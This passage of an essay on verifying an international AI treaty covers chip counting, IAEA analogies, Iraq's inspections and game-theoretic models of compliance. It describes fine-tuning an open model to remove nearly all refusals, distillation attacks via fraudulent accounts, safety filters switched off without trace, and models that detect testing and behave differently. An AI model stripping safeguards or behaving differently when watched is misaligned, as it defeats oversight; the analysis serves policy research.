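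These estimates mostly assume that nobody is trying hard to hide chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers where a government might conceal 100,000 H100s. Putting them under the sea is technically possible, but a large training run needs constant repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. A mine with its own power supply would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easiest of all, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention. It might be easier to detect once it was running, but its construction would reveal little. *How to Catch a GPU* agrees that hiding 100,000 chips would be hard, but says inspectors could never rule it out with full confidence.

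The cheat also has to keep people quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could use fewer people, and will need fewer still as AI takes over more of the engineering. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people than these lists name and stayed largely secret until 1989, so a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak.

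### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec compared 24 tools that the IAEA uses with possible equivalents for AI, and examined three in detail. She rated how feasible each would be now, considering technology, institutions, politics and time.

The most feasible option is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and passes them to analysts to confirm. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company, and Epoch AI's map is already a small part of such a database. Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add the results of safety tests or reports of misuse, but they would choose what to include.

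She gave the lowest rating to the inventory list, on which inspectors base their count of nuclear material. A company could easily write an AI version listing every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre, but she objects that no organisation has the authority to demand it. This is a problem for the view that countable objects make verification work, because the obstacle here is political even though the objects can be counted.

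Some other nuclear methods would work with little change. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and both would be useful in a data centre. The agency also checks building plans and visits plants during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose doing the same to find hidden racks. But Krawec notes that many of the agency's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Inspectors could tell that North Korea's declaration was false from the age of its plutonium, and that Iran's was false from particles on a wall. A chip carries no such trace of what it has computed, so if nobody recorded the work at the time, inspectors can't measure it later.

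### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material stays mostly within one industry, but AI chips are in general commercial use. Inspectors would first have to decide what counts as an AI chip. According to Harack and colleagues, the best graphics cards for video games are nearly as capable as AI chips. Developers could train AI models on these cards if an agreement left them out, but if it covered them, inspectors would have to deal with the owners of gaming computers.

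Armies and intelligence agencies may refuse all inspections. The draft treaty would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreigners, but it raises the concern that this would seem unfair. Lighter checks would also show a government where to hide forbidden work. The United States objected to exempting biodefence laboratories from the biological protocol for the same reason.

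An even more basic difference is that FLOP measure activity, not what a model can do. The draft treaty says that limiting capability would be preferable, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the treaty limits computing instead. Because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, it would also restrict research on training methods and on more efficient chips.

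Nuclear safeguards have nothing like the treaty's ban on research. The drafters' main precedent is an American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They propose to check the ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes such checks conceivable. But auditors would have to decide whether a scientist was improving a medical program, which the treaty allows, or AI in general, which it doesn't. Biological inspectors face much the same problem in telling vaccine research from weapons research.

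Counting chips also does little about models that already exist. The drafters concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one dangerously. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less, because existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superhuman AI. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

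## The view that AI capability can change while the hardware stays the same

Inspectors learn little about existing models from counting chips, so some people think AI is more like biology than plutonium. A data centre with 40,000 registered chips could run office software in the morning and do forbidden work in the afternoon, just as the Soviet weapons institutes could pass for vaccine makers.

Even people who want to count chips accept much of this. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty with the chip register. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that governments should stop developers from training dangerous models, because containing one after training may be prohibitively difficult. A leading model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

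Capability can grow without new hardware in five ways. An operator can change a model's settings and tools, train it further, or give it more computing time for each answer. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs or find algorithms that get the same result with less computation.

### Settings and tools

Two products the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026 differ in much the same way as the two racks described earlier. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, and separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has no hacking filter and is for a small group of approved organisations that defend computer networks.

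In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress with its filters on, although the testers weren't trying to get around them. The company says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists with the biology filter off and the hacking filter on.

Switching a filter off takes almost no computation and leaves no trace except in the operator's records. Companies also adjust filters for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to Fable 5's biology filter that substantially reduced false alarms. An inspector who saw that a filter had changed would still have to decide whether it was a routine correction or a violation.

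The effect of adding tools is harder to predict. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in a file while playing a card game, Fable 5 improved three times as much as the older Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game using only the pictures on the screen, while earlier models had struggled even with helper software. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a tool will help a new model as much, or as little, as it helped an old one.

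### Further training

Fine-tuning uses more computing than a settings change, but still very little. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (another name for a weight) and each token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Suppose an operator fine-tunes a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10⁸ tokens, roughly the text of 750 books:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 150,000 chip-seconds, or about 42 chip-hours

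This is less than a millionth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The model wouldn't fit in one chip's memory, but a server with eight chips could finish the work in about five hours. At a site with 40,000 chips, that would use about one part in two million of the computing time available in 90 days. To rule it out, inspectors would have to confirm how practically all of the chips' time was used, whereas confirming a fifth would rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The only lasting sign would be that the weights no longer matched an earlier fingerprint.

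OpenAI measured what further training could do to its model gpt-oss before releasing the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They cut its refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat human experts.

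The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about level with it on outside tests. OpenAI had judged that o3 would not help novices create known biological threats enough to count as a high risk. Further training unlocked and improved the model's abilities in biology, but didn't take it much beyond the best closed models of the time. This result helped OpenAI justify releasing its own product, though the company used its most effective training methods.

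Serious retraining can also take far more than the 42 chip-hours in the example. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Doing that much computation in a month would take about 700 chips, and the treaty's drafters were unsure how hard it would be to find a cluster of roughly that size.

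### More computing time for each answer

A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work, because it can try several approaches and correct its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this by varying the number of tokens models could use on each hacking task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* rates models by their time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

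Running a model to the larger limit is still cheap. A model uses about two operations per parameter per token, so 50 million tokens on a model with 10¹¹ parameters would take 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven chip-hours. Chips are often less efficient than this when they generate text, but AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with that limit at around $10, and the highest below $60. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year.

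To an outsider, one long task looks much like many short ones. The operator's records would show how many tokens each task used, but the chips and weights would not change. Daley thinks training compute is reasonable to monitor for now but is not a permanent measure of capability, because longer reasoning can add new abilities without a new training run.

Extra computing time doesn't help everywhere. AISI found that it helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Wallace and colleagues found no gain in biology from having their model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. So in some fields, a model's weights and training may limit it more than its computing time does.

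### Copying ability from a larger model

Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. It is a common and legitimate way to make cheaper products. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% as much computing to train.

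Distillation can also transfer abilities to a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on all of them would take about 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the computing in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A hundred chips could do that training in three days.

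Anthropic could see the flood of questions in this case because the companies were using its service. An inspector counting chips in China would have seen nothing unusual. A company that distils its own model, or a model whose weights are public, doesn't need anyone else's service, so no outside provider would see the questions.

### Better algorithms and data

Developers also need less computing each year to match an ability that someone has already achieved. Researchers estimate how much less by choosing a level of performance and tracking the least computing used to train a model that reaches it. Ho's personal best guess is that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. A widely used older estimate was a factor of 3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually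 be 60× per Year* (2025) calculated a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025.

The table starts with the 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It then shows how many chips would be enough to train a matching model in 90 days one and two years later.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 3,600 |
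| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 |
| 60 times | 530 | 9 |

Published estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given AI capability falls range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. After two years at the slowest rate, inspectors would still be looking for a large industrial site, while at the fastest they would be looking for a couple of servers. The data can't yet show which rate is closer to the truth, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models trained to do well on tests may be less useful at real work.

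Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text written by other models, rather than new algorithms. Neither changes how a data centre looks. The evidence of an advance might be a research paper, a few pages of code or a file of training text, and a developer could hide it by not publishing it.

### Why copied weights resemble a seed stock

A developer that deletes a model can restore it from a hidden copy, much as a laboratory that destroys its anthrax can regrow it from a hidden vial. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Normal training also leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its weights at intervals. Inspectors could watch a government erase every declared copy of a banned model and still not know about an undeclared one.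 Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

Weights are easier to keep than germs because they don't change or need to be regrown, but they can't be used without chips. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about 13 H100s, and the draft treaty would require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could therefore run a copied model of that size without declaring its hardware, although the machines could do only a limited amount of work.

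Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can legally copy them, run the model and retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* calls releasing a model with dangerous abilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Governments could ban such a model later, but they couldn't verify that everyone had deleted it. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though Barnett thinks the authorities would struggle to prove they had succeeded.

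Leading open models trail closed ones by several months. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had about the same hacking skills as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

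Zhipu achieved this with relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Zhipu and MiniMax combined. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, governments will have about that long to agree on a limit after a dangerous hacking skill first appears in a closed model. After that, anyone may be able to download a model with the same skill. An agreement could still restrict new training or large-scale use, but it couldn't realistically control who has the weights.

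### What a clean test result means

An agreement could require safety tests before a developer deploys a model, but the results would give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because they depend on the settings, tools and computing time that the testers gave it. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have stopped too early or used the wrong tools.

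Wallace and colleagues' results show how far a test can underestimate a model's capabilities. Someone who tested only the released version of gpt-oss would have recorded a score of zero on the written biology questions, on which the retrained version beat experts. Limiting how many tokens a model can use during a test can have a similar effect. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

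Testers can reduce the problem by raising the token limit until the score stops improving, but this can get expensive. AISI found that each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. If each doubling adds five percentage points, a 20-point increase takes 16 times as many tokens. A single run may cost only $10, but testers have to repeat many tasks many times. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

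Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with small thefts, but they can calculate how large a loss their accounts might miss. AI testers can't do the same for the capabilities their tests might miss, because nobody can list every tool and training method that someone might try later.

Clean results are still useful if the testers tried harder than a likely attacker could. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's best training methods and considerable expertise, so their results are good evidence about what a less skilled group could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. They are weaker evidence about what a government could do with it in 2027, when tools and methods may be better.

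### The reply that a large run has to come first

People who favour counting chips can reply that most of these shortcuts depend on an earlier large training run, since an operator can't fine-tune, equip or distil a strong model until someone has trained one. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker could afford to retrain gpt-oss but not to train a similar model from scratch. If governments had prevented the original training run, that attacker would have had no model to retrain.

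Companies also keep paying for bigger training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if cheap improvements worked as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. But the most capable model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after its initial training.

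Limits on large training runs might also slow the improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. These were the switch to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future advances work the same way, a ban on large runs would deprive developers of much of the benefit.

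Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the most important past advances took a lot of computing to develop and test. A secret group with a few servers might therefore struggle to invent new ones, although it could still use published ones.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Even if the extrapolation is right, many of the gains would already be available at 10²³ FLOP. 32 chips could reach that in 90 days, so a developer wouldn't need a large data centre to benefit from those gains.

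The reply is stronger for harms that require a model to do a lot of work. At seven chip-hours per task, an army running 100,000 long hacking tasks a day would need about 29,000 chips, nearly as many as the 90-day training run. A company using AI to do the work of thousands of researchers would also need many chips. Barnett accepts that if a model became dangerous only with a lot of computing, it might have to run on big clusters that inspectors were already monitoring. Harack and colleagues expect control over chips to remain useful however AI develops, because every model needs hardware to run on.

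Inspectors would still have to find out what those clusters were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. This could work for a model whose owner had kept it secret from the start, but not for one that anyone can download.

The reply is much weaker when a single success could do serious damage and existing models already have most of the necessary skill. Finding one serious flaw in widely used software or giving a trained biologist crucial advice may take a few chip-hours, though the biologist would still need a laboratory. For these capabilities, AI already looks more like biology. A limit on large runs works best for abilities that no existing model has, as long as governments agree on the limit before someone trains a model with those abilities.

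Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could take a model from a year or two ago, give it the best current training, tools and computing time, and compare it on a given ability with a new model trained in a much larger run. If the old model nearly matched the new one, banning new runs would do little to limit that ability. Wallace and colleagues did part of this for one model in two fields, but governments would need results for every ability they wanted to restrict.

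Researchers could also repeat the efficiency experiments with larger runs that include the effects of better data and later training. That would show whether the slow or the fast row of the table is more realistic, and so how long a limit on computing would last before governments had to lower it. Separate tests could keep adding computing time until a model stopped improving at a particular dangerous task. If the model needed millions of chip-hours to succeed, inspectors would have large data centres to look for, but they couldn't control the ability that way if it needed only a few.

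## Whether deep access can find a programme that looks civilian

If a dangerous ability needs only a few chips, inspectors would have to look for it at sites that appear to be doing ordinary work. UN inspectors faced a similar task in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq hid both nuclear and biological weapons programmes from inspectors who had much the same powers in each case, so the episode is as close as any to a controlled comparison of the two technologies.

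The Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, go to sites that Iraq had not declared, examine records, question staff, install cameras and fly over the country. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq had disarmed.

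The comparison is imperfect because the programmes differed in size. The nuclear programme filled several industrial sites, while the main biological laboratory had about 18 staff in the late 1980s. A laboratory that small would have been harder to find even if biology were as easy to inspect as uranium.

### The nuclear programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared reactors but did not discover that Iraq was trying to build a bomb. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on Iraqi government records captured in 2003, Iraq began hiding its nuclear work after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. By 1987 it had set up a weapons group at Tuwaitha, the site of its declared reactors. American and Israeli intelligence also missed most of the programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb within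 six months.

In April 1991 Iraq declared only the nuclear material it had already reported under safeguards. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* lists what Iraq left out, including plants for enriching uranium with electromagnets, two centrifuge sites and a weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. The first inspectors arrived on 15 May. According to an IAEA account, intelligence agencies had given them leads about centrifuges, but the inspectors' biggest discovery was the electromagnets. Iraq had buried most of this equipment, then dug it up and moved it from site to site by truck. At one military camp, guards held inspectors at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

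Iraq issued a fuller declaration in July but still denied working on weapons. In September the inspectors seized a large collection of documents. Iraq took most of them back for about six hours and removed the ones on weapon design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove what Al Atheer was for. Iraq admitted this on 21 October, just over five months after the first inspection.

The IAEA then had more than 50,000 square metres of buildings blown up, and by February 1994 it had removed all the known weapon-usable material from Iraq. Nearly all of this was fuel for research reactors, since Iraq had produced only a few grams itself. In a paper that the IAEA circulated, Iraq said the whole investigation took 5,057 person-days, which is less than the maximum inspection time over two years at the plutonium plant in the earlier example.

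Iraq hid much about its centrifuges, and about the crash effort of 1990, until August 1995. It had stripped its centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya to the frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. A government can therefore defeat environmental sampling if it is willing to rebuild the facility.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq told UNSCOM that its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic military research until 1990. It said Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert, made protein for animal feed. The inspectors doubted this, but fermenters are normal equipment in both protein plants and vaccine factories.

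In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, as nuclear inspectors do. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, records that the balance covered equipment and growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria. Unlike bacteria, growth medium does not multiply, and Iraq had bought it from foreign companies.

The United Nations (1995) published the figures the following April. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals to diagnose infections. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. The medium also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly after opening.

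Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had ordered so much by mistake and had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the material and the records in 1991. But none of the missing material had gone to regions without riots, and the damaged hospitals had received no replacements from the remaining 22 tonnes. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

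Other evidence pointed the same way. The animal house at Al Hakam had costly air filters suited to experiments with infectious agents. Iraq now called the site one of the world's largest protein plants, but had never publicly announced it. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter and bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a good size for spreading a biological weapon.

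The missing 17 tonnes worried Iraq's leaders. At a recorded meeting in May 1995, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, asked how they could "close" the 17 tonnes. *Sanctions with Inspectors* takes this to mean biological agents, but the number matches the amount of growth medium that was missing.

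On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for offensive use at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). Officials then directed the head of UNSCOM to Kamel's chicken farm, where he found more than half a million pages of weapons documents, most of them about nuclear weapons. Iraq now said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

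Iraq admitted the programme under pressure from the inspectors' accounts, five weeks before Kamel fled. His flight then brought out the filled weapons. American officials later drew the wrong lesson from the affair, with Vice-President Dick Cheney saying it showed that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do.

UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in May and June 1996, five years after the ceasefire, and the United Nations (1996) announced on 20 June that the work was complete. Even with powers that no arms control treaty has given inspectors, UNSCOM took more than four years to get Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, whereas the IAEA got an admission about nuclear weapons in five months.

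The method also may not work a second time. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium. That would have left inspectors with no foreign supplier's records to compare with Iraq's. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness in a country that made its own chips in secret.

### The doubt that remained

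By 1998 the IAEA had what it called a technically coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq's final declaration agreed with it. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) still warned that some uncertainty was inevitable. Inspectors could not rule out hidden documents or centrifuge parts, and they could not guarantee that they would detect a small set of centrifuges or weapon design studies done on a computer. Detecting a dangerous AI configuration would be difficult in much the same way as detecting those design studies, since both can be stored as files on an ordinary computer.

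The IAEA could tolerate these gaps because it had accounted for the material. FAS wrote in 1998 that Iraq lacked only the fissile material for a bomb, but that was the hardest part to get and the easiest for inspectors to look for. In an early 2003 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA said that no key nuclear disarmament issues had been outstanding when inspectors left in December 1998. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear work since then.

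Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, along with the records, so inspectors could never check the quantities. UNSCOM had reason to doubt such claims. Iraq had said it destroyed 89 long-range missiles when it had destroyed 83, to help hide that it had been making its own engines. According to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM also told the Security Council that Iraq had imported enough of one ingredient, yeast extract, to make three to four times the anthrax it declared.

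These questions were still open when UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002. Its list of unresolved issues started from UNSCOM's 1999 material-balance questions. In early 2003, inspectors were still trying to work out how many bombs of one type Iraq had made, after eight intact ones were dug up, two of them containing liquid.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used its home-made growth medium to produce anthrax after 1991, though it suspected that Iraq hoped to restart the programme one day. The IAEA's judgement had been right. The biological inspectors had also been right that there was a gap in the numbers, but it came from old production and lost records rather than a surviving programme. Inspectors had used material accounting to expose the biological programme,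 but they couldn't use it to prove that the programme was over.

UNSCOM was more successful at monitoring what Iraq did next. From 1995 it monitored 79 biological sites, of which only five were known to have played a major part in the weapons programme. The rest included 35 universities and research sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped run this system, credits it with deterring Iraq. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces her account, says nobody has ever found evidence of prohibited biological work from the monitoring period. That is a good record for a system that had to cover civilian sites such as breweries, although Iraq may have given up for other reasons.

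### What the inspections cost Iraq

Iraq had disarmed by the late 1990s, yet it kept blocking inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the transparency–security trade-off, which it argues can be so severe that no inspection would both reassure one side and be safe for the other.

The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while it demanded proof that he had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman point to reports that the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and used the inspections to contact coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The security service that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or this service, and American officials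 generally concluded from the obstruction that he had weapons to hide.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the fear that sanctions would continue whatever Iraq did. Saddam and his advisers came to believe they would, so they admitted only what they thought foreign governments already knew. When they revealed much more in 1995, UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden it. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998.

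The records support both accounts. Fear for the regime explains well why Iraq obstructed visits to particular buildings, but less well why it hid an animal-feed plant's past until 1995, since admitting that would not have helped anyone locate Saddam. Inspections that were safer for the regime might therefore not have been enough without a believable promise to lift the sanctions.

### When a deal can hold without inspections

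Coe and Vaynman set out their argument as a mathematical model of two states. One could arm in secret. The other could respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. Time passes in periods, and in each one the first state decides whether to cheat. If it lets no inspectors in, so that the other side has only its national technical means and spies, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

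The right side is the temptation to cheat. Trying to arm for one period costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both sides value next period's benefits less than today's.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. S, the surplus from the deal, is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the arming works, since everyone then learns of the new weapons. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails but the watching state detects it, which happens with probability τ. If Iraq was right that sanctions would stay regardless, it had no reward to lose, and no detection rate could have made cheating unattractive.

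Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 2, k is 0.2 and G is 8. If the chance of arming in a period is 10%, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal therefore holds if the other side detects at least 22% of failed attempts. The table shows the same calculation for faster arming.

| Chance of arming per period | Average time to arm | Temptation to cheat | Expected loss with perfect detection | Detection rate needed |
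|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 periods | 0.56 | 1.9 | 22% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 1.32 | 1.9 | 62% |
| 30% | About 3 periods | 2.08 | 1.9 | No rate is enough |

Above about 28%, the deal fails even if the other side detects every attempt, because the gain from cheating exceeds the reward. Fast breakout can therefore defeat a deal however good the monitoring is. Some people feared this in Iraq. Sines warned in *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* that even a few days without inspectors would be enough for Iraq to start rebuilding its production of biological agents.

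The result depends on the other numbers. If the reward rose from 2 to 3, a detection rate of 61% would be enough even in the bottom row. A faster response would also lower the rate needed. A period is roughly the time the other side needs to notice and react, so halving that time would cut a 30% chance per period to about 16%, and detecting roughly half of the attempts would be enough. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough that arming rarely succeeds within one. On that assumption, they prove that some level of monitoring can always support a deal, as long as the monitoring doesn't itself weaken the inspected state.

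That assumption looks doubtful for a limit on AI settings. An operator who can switch off a filter in minutes will almost certainly succeed before anyone reacts, so λ is close to 1. The term with τ is then close to zero, and better detection barely matters. With the numbers above, the reward would have to be about 7.8, nearly as large as the whole gain from cheating. Such a limit is more promising where G is small because a few hours or days of cheating would gain little.

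### What changes when inspectors are let in

A state can raise the detection rate by admitting inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman show that the deal must then also give each side at least as much as its alternatives would. The watching state could instead use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively, and the inspected state could throw the inspectors out and start arming openly.

The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. Suppose arming has a 20% chance per period, so that the deal needs a detection rate of about 62%, and that satellites and spies provide 30%. Visits to ordinary factories might raise this to 50%, and visits to palaces to 70%. If the palace visits would tell an enemy how to stage a coup, the safe maximum is 50% and there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one. (This ignores the way openness also changes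 the value of punishment.)

An inspected state may fear exposing weakness as much as exposing secret weapons. Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The same governments did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

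Negotiators can sometimes make access less risky for the inspected state. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, including the low-resolution X-rays described earlier. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but a neutral inspector offers little protection if one side's spies can join the team.

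The model is probably too optimistic about inspections because it assumes that a state can make its arming visible enough by opening up further. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that inspectors could have seen enough, but the group worked in an occupied country and had the old government's records. No government would agree to that much access in a treaty. The IAEA, which had much less access, could not promise to detect a design study on a computer.

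Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that an honest state never sets off an alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway. Iraq in 2003 is close to such a case, since it had disarmed but could not explain its old records. False alarms are likely to be common wherever permitted and forbidden work look alike, and they give even an honest government a reason to refuse inspections.

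## Whether a limit set in software has ever been verified

Inspectors in Iraq often had to work out which buildings mattered, but inspectors checking a limit on AI settings could find the right machine and still not know how its owner had set it. Similar problems have come up with missile launchers, bombers, diesel cars, slot machines and graphics cards. In the arms control cases, governments either relied on hardware they could see or never resolved the dispute. Regulators have done better at checking software within a single country, especially in casinos.

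### The launchers in Romania and Poland

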